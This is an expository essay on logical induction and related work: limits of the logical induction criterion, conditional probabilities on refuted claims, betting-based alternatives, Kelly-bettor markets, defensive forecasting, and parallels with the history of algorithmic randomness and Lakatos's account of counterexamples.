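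Two logical inductors over the same theory can also forever assign different prices to a sequence of sentences on the day each one comes up. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example of two such markets, where $\varphi_n$ is the sentence "the first market's price for $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents". The first market's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, because a price clearly above or below that would reveal whether the sentence is true. The second market faces traders with enough time to run the first one, so its prices approach a dollar for the true sentences and zero for the false ones.

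In early 2016, averaging the two partial solutions failed because half of each one's error remained. Averaging two complete solutions can also fail. The average price can be about 75 cents when a sentence is true and 25 cents when it is false, so a fast trader can buy when the price is above 50 cents, sell when it is below, and gain about 25 cents a share.

### A million bad days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price on day 23 to 0.

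To see why, suppose a trader exploits the spoiled market. A second trader can place the same orders in the original market, with the spoiled prices copied into its code wherever the first trader's formulas refer to them. The two traders' net worth differs only by a finite amount, because of what they paid on the spoiled days, so the second trader would exploit the original market.

A market could satisfy the logical induction criterion even if it charged 90 cents for "1+1=3" and for each of the ten claims about a digit of pi throughout its first million days, then switched to sensible prices. If it completed one day per second, the bad prices would last eleven and a half days. With a trillion bad days instead of a million, they would last nearly 32,000 years, and the market would still satisfy the criterion.

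Coherent limits have the same weakness, but the logical induction criterion improves on them. An algorithm with a coherent limit can keep misjudging new remote digits of pi forever, while a logical inductor must eventually stop, assuming that no efficient method predicts the digits. The criterion doesn't specify when. The published algorithm isn't designed to output nonsense for any period, but "Logical Induction" describes its convergence bounds as poor and calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

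### Correct prices that fail the test

The criterion is also surprisingly strict. A logical inductor's prices converge to coherent limits, which might be seen as the opinions of a reasoner who has finished thinking. Yet *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that a market quoting those limits every day would fail the criterion.

The proof uses undecidable sentences arranged in a tree. Level $m$ has $2^m$ sentences, of which exactly one is true, and the theory never settles which. The limiting prices at each level add up to a dollar, so at least one sentence at level 20 costs no more than about a millionth of a dollar. A trader goes through the whole tree, buying a dollar's worth of one sentence each day and selling it the next day at the same price. It is never down by more than a dollar. But on the day it holds the cheap sentence at level 20, its shares would be worth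 about a million dollars in some plausible world, and deeper levels offer larger amounts without end. (A commenter pointed out that the tree in the original proof has some impossible branches, and that sentences referring to themselves can repair it.)

Over Peano arithmetic no algorithm can compute those limits, so nobody could run this market. The definition of exploitation is more worrying. A deductive process might announce one result a day from a fixed series of coin tosses that a computer program generated in advance. A market has a copy of the program, so it charges a dollar for every true claim about the tosses and nothing for every false one.

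By the 2016 definition, a trader can exploit a market whose every price is correct. On day $n$, the trader takes $n$ free shares in the wrong result for the next toss. Until the result is announced, those shares are worth $n$ dollars in some plausible world, so the trader's net worth has no upper bound. The shares become worthless the next day, but because they were free, its net worth never falls below 0.

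*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests two ways to weaken the definition. One ignores a trader's unlimited gains unless the worlds in which it makes them have positive total weight. The other requires that the trader's net worth tend to infinity in some world, so that brief peaks don't count.

If brief peaks don't count, traders can't exploit the coin market, because only one world survives all the announcements and every share costs exactly what it is worth in that world. Constant prices in general can probably still be exploited. A commenter sketches a trader, leaving some details about continuity open, that buys longer and longer conjunctions of unsettled sentences. It spends $2^{-n}$ dollars on the $n$th conjunction, at a price of at most $2^{-n}$, so it gets at least one share each time. The trader spends at most a dollar in total, and if all the sentences are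 true it owns infinitely many winning shares.

### Answers known in advance

Letting the coin market pass the weaker test creates a new problem, because that market has learned nothing. It passes only because its builder knew what the deductive process would announce. Given a different series of tosses, it would keep pricing false claims at a dollar. Commenters on an introductory guide to logical induction made the general point that the criterion judges prices relative to a single deductive process, so someone who designs an algorithm for that process can use foreknowledge instead of induction.

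The coin market shows that the claim holds for a weak version of the criterion. The original version rejects this market, but only because it counts profits that disappear by the next day. Peano arithmetic also provides some protection, because no one can compute fixed, coherent prices for all its sentences in advance.

A more direct remedy is to require one algorithm to succeed for every deductive process, given only what the process has published so far. The coin market fails this requirement because, if the announced tosses always differ from its predictions, a trader can sell the predicted result for a dollar each day and never pay anything out. Even if a prediction came true, the trader would only hand back the dollar. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues meets the requirement, since their construction takes any deductive process as input.

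This stronger requirement may also make the choice between the weak and original versions unimportant. One researcher has reported an unpublished theorem that the same algorithms satisfy both versions once success is required for every deductive process. The researcher was working from memory, allowed for extra technical assumptions, and had still not written up the proof when a reader later asked for it. One reason to believe the theorem is that if a trader is ahead in a world that is plausible today, some other deductive process has published the same things so far and will go on to confirm that world, which turns the trader's temporary gain into a lasting profit under that process.

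Requiring success everywhere adds to the definition by testing the method that produces the prices instead of one record of them, and the existing method already meets this requirement. The old clauses were different because each picked out a class of sentences and prescribed how their probabilities should behave.

### Conditioning on a refuted claim

Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that Fermat's last theorem is true, but many could still say what would follow if it were false. There would be an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a particular kind of equation) that isn't modular. This seems a better answer than "everything", although in logic the negation of a theorem implies every sentence.

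A market can try to represent such judgments with conditional probabilities,

$$P_n(A\mid B)=\frac{P_n(A\land B)}{P_n(B)}.$$

If $B$ is refutable, both prices on the right tend to 0, and their ratio may vary almost arbitrarily. For example, prices of 0.2 and 0.4 cents give a conditional probability of 50%. If the prices later fall to 0.009 and 0.01 cents, it rises to 90%.

The problem arises because a bet on $A$ given $B$ is called off if $B$ is false, and both sides get their money back. Once the deductive process has refuted $B$, a trader who understood what would have followed from it earns no more than one who guessed, so the criterion does not push the ratio toward the right value. One reader suggested using the ratios from the days before the price of $B$ reaches 0, and perhaps taking their limit, but no theorem shows that the ratios converge or that their limit would be sensible. Undecidable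 statements don't have this problem, because their limiting prices are strictly between 0 and 1.

The same gap affects decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed 40 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if some remote digit of pi is odd. If it values the ticket at 30 cents, it always takes the 40 cents. Its estimate is then about a choice it never makes, so it never receives a result that would correct the estimate.

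*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies the idea behind logical induction to decisions. It replaces traders with hypotheses, which recommend an option and promise a reward. Roughly, a rational agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. The agent would therefore test a hypothesis that promises 50 cents on average for the ticket. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the hypothesis keeps its promise, and the agent learns to prefer the ticket.

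The agent gets this knowledge by sometimes choosing the option it currently considers worse. The theory also applies only where rewards arrive. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that in the theory's examples the reward depends on a logical question that has an answer by a fixed time. They were interested in bets on questions without such an answer.

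### Bets that no proof settles

The value of a ticket that pays when someone proves a sentence depends on whether the sentence is provable, not whether it is true. If neither $\varphi$ nor $\neg\varphi$ is provable, tickets on both would be worthless. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares in every plausible world, so a share of $\varphi$ and a share of $\neg\varphi$ are always worth a dollar together. But this constrains only the sum of the two prices. A trader with a large enough budget can hold the price of an undecidable sentence near 60 cents by buying below that price and selling above it. In another logical inductor, a different trader might hold it near 10 cents, and no theorem would ever show that either price was wrong.

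Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that logical induction starts from a particular theory without explaining why we should believe it. They would like the explanation to be that formal theories make money in the market. Their other objection is that logical induction ignores how "there is" and "for every" relate a general claim to its instances. This objection is slightly overstated, because in the limit the price of "there is an $x$ with property $F$" is never lower than the price of "7 has property $F$". Logical induction does fail the Gaifman condition, which no computable approximation with a coherent limit over arithmetic can satisfy.

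Checking larger and larger finite ranges does not always settle a bet correctly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. The claim is false, but it is true within every finite range because each range has a largest number, such as 100 among the numbers up to 100.

They propose to settle bets by playing a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier defends the sentence and a Falsifier attacks it. At each "for every", the Falsifier names a finite set of numbers, and at each "there is", the Verifier does. When no such phrase remains, a calculation can check the resulting statement, and the winner gets a dollar.

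In a game about the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier might name one million. The Verifier can reply with 1,000,037, since it and 1,000,039 are both prime, and collect the dollar. A share in the conjecture is the right to play as the Verifier. In the proposed market, programs trade these shares and play the games with their own money. A program exploits the market only if its cash grows without limit, so the test no longer involves imagined worlds.

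Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state two main results. The first is that the price of every sentence converges. The second is that the limit is a dollar if some program can win as Verifier against every program playing Falsifier, and zero if some program can win as Falsifier against every program playing Verifier. They admit that the second result does not cover sentences for which neither side has a winning program.

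However, the results can't all be right if an algorithm computes the prices, as the sentence $W$ from the discussion of the Gaifman condition shows. For this market, $W$ is the claim that for every $k$, the price of $W$ is below $1/k$ dollars on some day after day $k$.

- If $W$ is true, a Verifier can answer any $k$ by running the market until it finds a suitable day. The price should therefore approach a dollar, but because $W$ is true, it keeps returning towards 0.
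- If $W$ is false, there is some $k$, say 20, after which the price never drops below 5 cents. The Falsifier can win by naming 20. The price should therefore approach 0, but it never drops below 5 cents.

The weak point appears to be a rule that lets players pass while they work out a move. Someone who holds a share in a "for every" sentence collects nothing until an opponent names a number, and the rules let the opponent pass forever. This brings back the problem of bets that never settle. The proof assumes that a program with a winning strategy can turn its shares into cash, which it can't do if the game never ends.

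### The logic built into the bets

In a logical inductor, the prices of a claim and its negation come to add up to a dollar. Trading produces this result only because every plausible world must obey the truth tables. Without that rule, the pair need not be worth a dollar, and a trader who buys both for less can't count on a profit.

An unpublished version of logical induction uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every claim is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a claim and its negation need not add up to a dollar, but they do after conditioning on one of the two being true.

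A more radical project, still unfinished, is to start with a market in goods of any kind and work out which exchanges can never lose money. A certificate that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow is worth at least as much as one that pays a dollar only if it rains tomorrow after a cloudy morning. Exchanging the second for the first is therefore safe, which corresponds to the rule that "A and B" implies A. Selling a good short while setting aside a dollar to cover the debt leaves a position worth a dollar minus the price of the good. This resembles negation in Łukasiewicz logic, in which claims can be true to a degree.

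Logical induction therefore doesn't give an independent argument for classical probability. De Finetti's argument had the same limitation, since his tickets also paid according to the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not".

The market, by contrast, is not an extra assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a market containing all efficient traders satisfies the criterion. A later argument shows the converse, that any prices satisfying the criterion could have come from such a market. It starts with the given prices and all the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, and adds one trader who takes the other side of every order. Supply then equals demand, so the market can quote the given prices.

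This would work for any prices if the extra trader had unlimited money. But its budget is finite, so it stays solvent only if the other traders' combined winnings are bounded. If one of them could exploit the prices, the extra trader would go bankrupt.

The argument needs two small additions. First, the total winnings of infinitely many traders can be unbounded even when each trader's winnings are bounded, so we have to scale down their budgets enough to keep the total finite. Suitable budgets always exist, although an algorithm may not be able to find them. Second, the extra trader cancels every order at any price, so the market could just as well quote other prices. The trader must therefore also offer to buy below the desired price and sell above it, which costs nothing as long as the market quotes that price.

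With these additions, the result resembles Gaifman's theorem that every coherent assignment is a mixture of complete theories. It describes all logical inductors in one form but doesn't help choose among them, because the extra trader's bets can reflect almost any opinion about what the others leave open.

### Estimates without a limit

None of these changes gives a user a good estimate by a stated time. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu took a different approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), studying the informal arguments mathematicians use to estimate quantities they can't calculate. In such an argument, mathematicians treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then correct the estimate.

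Twin primes are an example. A random hundred-digit number $n$ is prime with a probability of about 1/230. If we treat $n$ and $n+2$ as unrelated, the probability that both are prime is about 1 in 53,000. Noticing that $n+2$ is odd whenever $n$ is odd doubles the estimate to about 1 in 26,500. We can then consider division by 3. A large prime $n$ leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and if the remainder is 1, then 3 divides $n+2$. The chance that 3 does not divide $n+2$ is therefore 1/2 rather than 2/3, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 35,000.

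Each step takes a few lines of arithmetic and produces a usable number immediately, without running a market for an unknown number of days. A reader can also see which observation moved the estimate and by how much. However, it is hard to say in general which observations should count. A one-sided selection of true facts could skew an estimate, much as Demski's troll did with true theorems.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu call an algorithm that turns such arguments into numbers a heuristic estimator. They list properties that a good estimator should have and find that no existing candidate has them all. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. Before 2016, researchers on logical uncertainty also had a list of desired properties and no algorithm that satisfied them all.

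## Was it a reformulation, and when is one worth attempting?

Researchers looking for a heuristic estimator now face the choice that researchers on logical uncertainty faced before 2016. They can keep amending a list of desired properties or look for a different kind of condition. Logical induction is a precedent for the second option only if Garrabrant and his colleagues did find a different kind of condition, and whether they did depends on which earlier work one compares theirs with.

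### Clauses and bookmakers

Gaifman, Hutter, Demski and the inventors of inductive coherence all set conditions that probabilities had to satisfy. The logical induction criterion instead applies to a whole history of prices and requires that traders can't exploit it. Because this changes both what the requirement applies to and the form it takes, the criterion is a reformulation relative to their work.

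Compared with de Finetti's work, though, logical induction looks less like a reformulation, because he already had a single condition about bets. Garrabrant and his colleagues changed who may bet, which worlds count in calculating a loss, and how large a profit must be to matter, and each change looks like an amendment to that condition. Hacking and Eells had wanted a weaker betting argument decades earlier, and Garrabrant and his colleagues describe their approach as similar in spirit to Hacking's.

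They also say that one can see the criterion as a weakening of de Finetti's rule against Dutch books, but this isn't strictly true. A weaker rule permits everything the original permits, but de Finetti's rule allows the market that prices computer-generated coin tosses with perfect foresight, and the 2016 criterion rejects it. The criterion also permits many prices that de Finetti's rule forbids, so neither rule is weaker than the other.

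The criterion therefore differs from de Finetti's, but it isn't necessarily original. Other researchers had already used gamblers to judge probabilities, and even to produce them.

### Bettors who gain influence by being right

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied a market whose bettors follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. If a ticket costs $p_m$ and a bettor gives the event a higher probability $p$, she spends a fraction $(p-p_m)/(1-p_m)$ of her wealth on tickets. If her probability is lower than the price, she bets against the event by the corresponding rule. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' probabilities.

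Suppose an optimist and a pessimist have 50 cents each and give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%. The price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens is then 60 cents. The optimist stakes half her money on the event, and the pessimist stakes a third of his against it. If it happens, she ends up with about 67 cents and he has 33. If they give the next such event the same probabilities as before, the price will be 67 cents. An observer who began by thinking each of them equally likely to be right would get the same figures from Bayes' theorem.

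Beygelzimer and her co-authors also prove a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the events come about. A forecast's loss is $\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to what happened. If a bettor starts with a share $w$ of all the money, the market's total loss exceeds hers by at most $\ln(1/w)$. With a hundred equally rich bettors, the market's total loss is never more than 4.6 above the best bettor's, however many rounds they play. The proof uses the fact that bets only move money between bettors, so nobody can end up with more than all of it. The limit on what a single trader can win from a logical inductor holds for a similar reason, which is that the trading firm's holdings can never exceed a dollar.

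Even traders who consult the market's own price had a precedent. A cautious bettor might stake only a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that she then bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose probability is $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)p_m$, where $p$ is her own probability and $p_m$ is the market price. If $\lambda$ is 0, she accepts the price and stakes nothing, like an expert who abstains.

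Garrabrant and his co-authors acknowledge this debt and describe their results as an extension of the idea to every sentence of a formal language. The extension is large. Each bettor in the 2012 market, unlike a trader in a logical inductor, needs an opinion about the event itself. The 2012 guarantee also compares the market only with its own bettors, so a market of ignorant bettors may forecast badly.

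### Forecasts chosen against a gambler

An even closer precursor dates from 2004. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game in which a player called Skeptic bets against a player called Forecaster. In each round, Skeptic announces a function $S_n(p)$, the number of tickets he would buy if the forecast were $p$. A negative number means a sale. Forecaster then announces her forecast $p_n$. The outcome $y_n$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and Skeptic's capital becomes

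$$K_n=K_{n-1}+S_n(p_n)\,(y_n-p_n).$$

The last term has the same form as a trader's order for a single sentence in logical induction.

If $S_n$ is continuous, Forecaster can prevent Skeptic from ever gaining. She chooses a forecast at which he would neither buy nor sell, if there is one. Otherwise, continuity implies that he buys at every price or sells at every price. If he always buys, she announces 1, and he pays a dollar for a ticket worth at most a dollar. If he always sells, she announces 0, and he gets nothing for the tickets he sells. Garrabrant and his colleagues use the same argument for many sentences at once, which is why they need Brouwer's theorem.

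The result turns laws of probability into forecasting methods. The forecaster writes down a continuous strategy that would make Skeptic rich whenever a law fails, then chooses forecasts that keep the strategy from making money. To satisfy several laws, the forecaster divides Skeptic's starting money among several strategies, much as the trading firm in "Logical Induction" (2016) combines its traders.

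A badly chosen law leads to worthless forecasts. Suppose the only requirement is that the average forecast match the frequency of rain in the long run. Forecaster can announce a probability of 1 whenever there have been more rainy days so far than her forecasts add up to, and 0 whenever there have been fewer. Vovk and colleagues show that her accumulated error then never exceeds 1, so after a thousand days her average is within a tenth of a percentage point of the frequency, even though every forecast was 0 or 1. They get more sensible forecasts by testing calibration, which requires that it rain on about 30% of the days with forecasts near 30%, and similarly for other values.

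An example by the statistician Philip Dawid seems to show that calibration can't be guaranteed. In the example, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast below 50% is too low and the rest are too high. A defensive forecaster responds by moving ever closer to 50%, where a continuous test can't distinguish forecasts just below the threshold from those just above it. The paradoxical sentence about its own price poses the same problem and has the same solution.

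Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, traces the idea behind defensive forecasting to Leonid Levin, who proved in 1976 that for any test of a broad kind, some assignment of probabilities passes it whatever happens. For the most comprehensive test, no algorithm can compute that assignment. Defensive forecasting gives up this generality so that a computer can produce the forecasts. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, still consider the technique underappreciated, and present it as a general way to derive a forecasting method from a clear statement of how one will evaluate the forecasts.

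### What was new in 2016

By 2004, researchers had the continuity requirement, prices set against a known strategy, a condition about gamblers, and a method for merging many gamblers into one. "Logical Induction" doesn't mention defensive forecasting in its survey of earlier work, though it describes that survey as incomplete. Garrabrant came to logical induction through sleeping experts.

Garrabrant and his colleagues made most of their additions because they were working with mathematical sentences. Beygelzimer's bettors and Vovk's Skeptic learn the outcome at the end of each round, so their wealth is always a definite number. Bets on sentences may never settle, so logical induction has to measure a trader's wealth in every plausible world. Logical relations between sentences matter here because they determine which worlds remain plausible. Garrabrant and his colleagues also protect the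 market against all polynomial-time traders at once, whereas a defensive forecaster starts from a chosen law.

"Logical Induction" seems to have brought an existing reformulation into a field that had worked mainly with lists of requirements, and rebuilt it for bets that may never settle. This makes it less of a conceptual leap than it first appears. It also suggests that people stuck with a list of requirements should look at how neighboring fields judge similar objects.

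### The definition of a random sequence

The theory of random sequences went through a similar change. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, tell its history. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed to base probability theory on infinite sequences of outcomes, which he called collectives. He had two requirements, stated here for a fair coin with results 0 and 1:

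1. The share of ones tends to one half.
2. The share stays the same in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. The rule must decide whether to include each toss by looking only at earlier tosses.

The alternating sequence 0101… meets the first requirement but not the second, since picking every second toss gives only ones. Von Mises justified the second requirement with the observation that every system for beating a casino eventually fails.

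If every function counts as a selection rule, no sequence qualifies, because for any sequence some rule picks exactly the positions of its ones. In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that suitable sequences exist for any countable set of rules, which seemed to save the definition.

Jean Ville showed in 1939 that it was still too weak. For any countable set of rules, he built a sequence that satisfies both requirements but in which the zeros never fall behind the ones. A fair coin has probability 0 of producing such a sequence. The construction sorts the tosses by which rules would pick them, and alternates zeros and ones within each group, starting with a zero. If the only rule is "pick every toss that follows a one", the result is

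$$0\ 1\ 0\ 0\ 1\ 1\ 0\ 0\ 1\ 1\ \dots$$

The tosses that follow a one are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, as the rule requires. But whenever the sequence so far has equal numbers of zeros and ones, the next toss is a zero. A gambler who bets everything on zero each time this happens turns \$1 into \$1,024 after ten bets.

A new rule can catch this sequence by picking the tosses that come when the counts are equal, but the construction then produces another sequence with the same defect. For the construction to work against every rule a computer can follow, the lead of the zeros has to grow without limit, but it can grow so slowly that the frequencies still tend to one half. Selection rules can't detect this lead because they detect only wrong frequencies, yet a gambler who bets a dollar on zero every time gets steadily richer.

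Ville therefore proposed to judge sequences by gamblers who start with a fixed sum, may stake any part of it and can't borrow. If $m(x)$ is a gambler's capital after a series of tosses $x$, the fairness of the bets means that

$$m(x)=\frac{m(x0)+m(x1)}{2}.$$

A sequence fails if the capital of some gambler in a chosen countable class grows without bound. Ville showed that for each selection rule, there is a gambler whose capital grows without bound on every sequence the rule would reject, so a sequence that meets the new condition also meets the old one.

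His argument did not persuade everyone. The probabilist William Feller repeated the main point in a review and wrote that Ville's reasons for the change were unfathomable. In 1940 Alonzo Church defined random sequences using computable selection rules. As Bienvenu and Shen note, he could have used computable gamblers instead, but probably didn't realize their importance.

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf published a different definition of a random sequence, based on tests. A test is an algorithm that takes any margin, such as 1%, and lists opening runs of tosses. The probability that a fair coin produces any of the listed runs must be no more than the margin. A sequence fails the test if, for every margin, it begins with one of the listed runs. Martin-Löf called a sequence random if it passes all such tests, and proved that there is a universal test such that any sequence that passes it passes all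 the others. A few years later Claus-Peter Schnorr found an equivalent condition about gamblers, in which an algorithm need only be able to approximate each gambler's capital from below.

### How far the parallel goes

In both fields, researchers replaced a list of particular regularities with a condition on a whole class of opponents or tests, then proved many of the old regularities as theorems. They also had to limit the class, because allowing every selection rule would leave no collectives, and traders with unlimited computing time would beat every computable market over arithmetic.

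The right limit was open to dispute in both cases. Schnorr saw no reason to approximate a gambler's capital from below but not from above, and preferred a narrower class of gamblers, under which more sequences count as random. According to *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020), researchers have since introduced many other versions. The choice of polynomial time for traders is at least as open to dispute, since Garrabrant and his colleagues made it largely for mathematical convenience.

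People also disagree about whether Martin-Löf's 1966 definition repairs von Mises's idea or replaces it. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) agrees with Martin-Löf that a version of his definition captures exactly the collective von Mises wanted. But *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) calls Ville's principle "completely foreign to von Mises" and finds neither approach satisfactory, partly because no algorithm can construct the universal test. Bienvenu and Shen add that one could keep von Mises's requirements as a partial description, enough to define probability but not to capture everything random sequences have in common.

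The parallel fails in several places. Coherence, the Gaifman condition and computable approximation conflict with one another, whereas von Mises's requirements, once Wald had limited the rules, were too weak but didn't conflict. Ville tested a sequence against a fixed probability of one half, while Garrabrant and his colleagues test prices against the fixed truths of arithmetic. A logical inductor is also computable, unlike a sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense.

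The most important difference is that Martin-Löf's definition has support from independent definitions and logical induction does not. Martin-Löf's tests, Schnorr's gamblers and, from the 1970s, a measure of how far one can compress a sequence all turned out to identify the same sequences, which makes the definition look like more than the choice of one mathematician. The known alternative description of logical induction, as a market that contains all efficient traders, is not independent because it uses the same traders as the original definition.

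### Excluding a counterexample or revising a concept

In *Proofs and Refutations* (first published 1963–64), the philosopher Imre Lakatos studied what mathematicians do with counterexamples. His main case is Euler's formula, which says that for solids with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube satisfies it, since $8-12+6=2$, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside is a counterexample, since $16-24+12=4$.

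One response, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, is to redefine "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. Another is to restrict the theorem to safe cases, such as solids without dents or holes. Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that the counterexample breaks. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face and flattens the rest onto a plane, which is impossible for the hollow cube. Making this step a condition of the theorem yields a new concept, a solid whose surface can be flattened in this way.

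Some repairs in logical uncertainty look like a cautious retreat. When the Gaifman condition conflicted with the requirement that every consistent sentence have positive probability, Hutter and his co-authors exempted the sentences that caused the conflict. The exemption was well designed, but it left the idea of a good probability assignment largely unchanged.

Logical induction puts two limits on traders, a time limit and a continuity requirement, and both came from inspecting arguments. Eells and others had found the weak step in de Finetti's argument, which ignores how much mathematics the bookmaker knows. The time limit makes that knowledge part of the condition. The fixed-point argument needs continuity, and Vovk and his co-authors had adopted it for essentially the same reason. Continuity also lets a logical inductor hold accurate opinions about its own prices. These are reasons not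 to dismiss it as monster-barring, even though it excludes the trader who wins on paradoxical sentences.

In Lakatos's account, there is no sharp line between repair and reformulation. A mathematician who keeps adding the failed steps of a proof to the theorem as conditions is amending the theorem, but after enough amendments it may concern a different concept. On this view, the useful question is whether an amendment comes from understanding why the old argument failed or only from wanting to exclude the counterexample.

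### Four possible signs

Four features of the history might have told researchers that a new kind of condition was due.

| Possible sign | Logical uncertainty | Random sequences | Visible before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements that provably conflict | Coherence, the Gaifman condition and computable approximation | Only if every selection rule counts | Yes |
| Trivial or worthless solutions | Estimates that are absurd until a proof appears | Ville's sequences | Yes |
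| Partial solutions that don't combine | Inductive coherence and the Benford test | No clear counterpart | Yes, for less than a year |
| Properties nobody built in | Calibration, trust in later opinions and others | Laws of chance beyond stable frequencies | No |

Conflict is the most striking of these and perhaps the least useful, because an impossibility theorem is a good reason to look for a requirement to drop but only a weak reason to change the kind of requirement. It was clear by 2013 that some requirement had to be dropped, but Demski's prior had already avoided the conflict by giving up the Gaifman condition. Logical inductors give up the same condition, so the change of 2016 didn't resolve the conflict. For random sequences, Wald removed a conflict just by limiting the rules. The proof that a troll can manipulate a Bayesian mathematician also seemed to rule out a whole approach,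 until Eisenstat found a repair that partly worked.

A requirement with trivial solutions has missed its purpose, and the natural response is to improve it. This often works, as it did when the generalised Benford test replaced the original one. Ville's theorem is much stronger evidence that a requirement needs replacing rather than repairing, because it covers every countable set of selection rules, so adding more rules of the same kind can't help. No one proved a comparable theorem about clauses for logical uncertainty, though one would have been an excellent reason to stop writing them.

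Inductive coherence and the Benford test don't conflict, so the difficulty of combining partial solutions had to come from the methods or from how researchers had stated the problem. But the failure to combine them is less informative than it looks, because only a few people had tried, and for less than a year. The history of randomness gives a reason for patience, since a repair there eventually joined two approaches that had seemed not to fit together. Martin-Löf first tried to define random sequences as those whose opening runs are all as hard to compress as possible, up to a constant, and found that no such sequence exists. In the 1970s Levin and Gregory Chaitin slightly changed the measure of compression, which made the idea work.

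Unexpected properties are the best evidence that a new condition is a good one, but they appear only after someone has found the condition, so they can't be the reason to look for it. One of the ten desiderata that Garrabrant and his colleagues derived from their criterion is a form of self-trust. Paradoxical claims need separate treatment, but for other claims self-trust means roughly that a logical inductor's probability for a claim, given that it will later assign the claim more than 95%, is at least about 95%.

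The count of ten is somewhat generous, because it reflects the logic of the finished paper. By Garrabrant's account, he was looking for an algorithm that would pass the Benford test and have a coherent limit, and both aims correspond to desiderata among the ten. That still leaves eight properties he wasn't directly pursuing, which is impressive.

A better guide than any of the four may be whether one kind of opponent can exploit every known failure. Ville's gamblers get rich both on sequences that break von Mises's rules and on sequences that break other laws of chance. Garrabrant's gamblers likewise exploit failures in both halves of his problem. Someone with a list of requirements can look for such an opponent before finding a solution, and the search takes little effort. But this suggestion comes from the same two cases, so they can't also confirm it.

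### Hindsight and the old list

Both cases are famous because they succeeded, while failed attempts to change the question leave few records. One recent attempt, the market in which players settle bets by naming numbers, runs into a contradiction if an algorithm computes its prices. The two successes also aren't independent, since both depend on gambling, and the methods of 2016 come partly from the study of randomness, through Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction. The two successes may show only that betting is a good way to reason about probability.

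The decisive step also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, because in both fields the parts were available for years before anyone put them together. Ville described his gamblers in 1939, and a year later Church had a definition of computability that could be applied to them, but the betting definition arrived only around 1970. Schnorr hadn't read Ville's book and learned of the idea indirectly. Defensive forecasting was available for about twelve years before the logical induction criterion appeared.

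Changing the question also risks choosing an easier one. The old list of desiderata is the main protection against this. Its seventeen items failed as joint requirements because some of them conflict, but they could still be used to test a condition that mentions few of them. Logical induction meets twelve. It fails three, which concern universal claims, efficiency, and deciding what to think about. Garrabrant and his colleagues say it is unclear whether it meets the remaining two, which concern impossible suppositions and old evidence.

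This test has its own weaknesses. The seventeen items draw on earlier work, but the people who chose and worded them were presenting a solution in the same paper. They concede that readers could disagree about how well the algorithm meets some items, because it meets them only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. Logical induction fails Savage's request that a theory allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. For someone waiting on a long computation, that item may matter more than several of the twelve that logical induction meets. In a fairer test, people other than the new condition's inventors would compile the list, and the condition's intended users would choose the weights beforehand.
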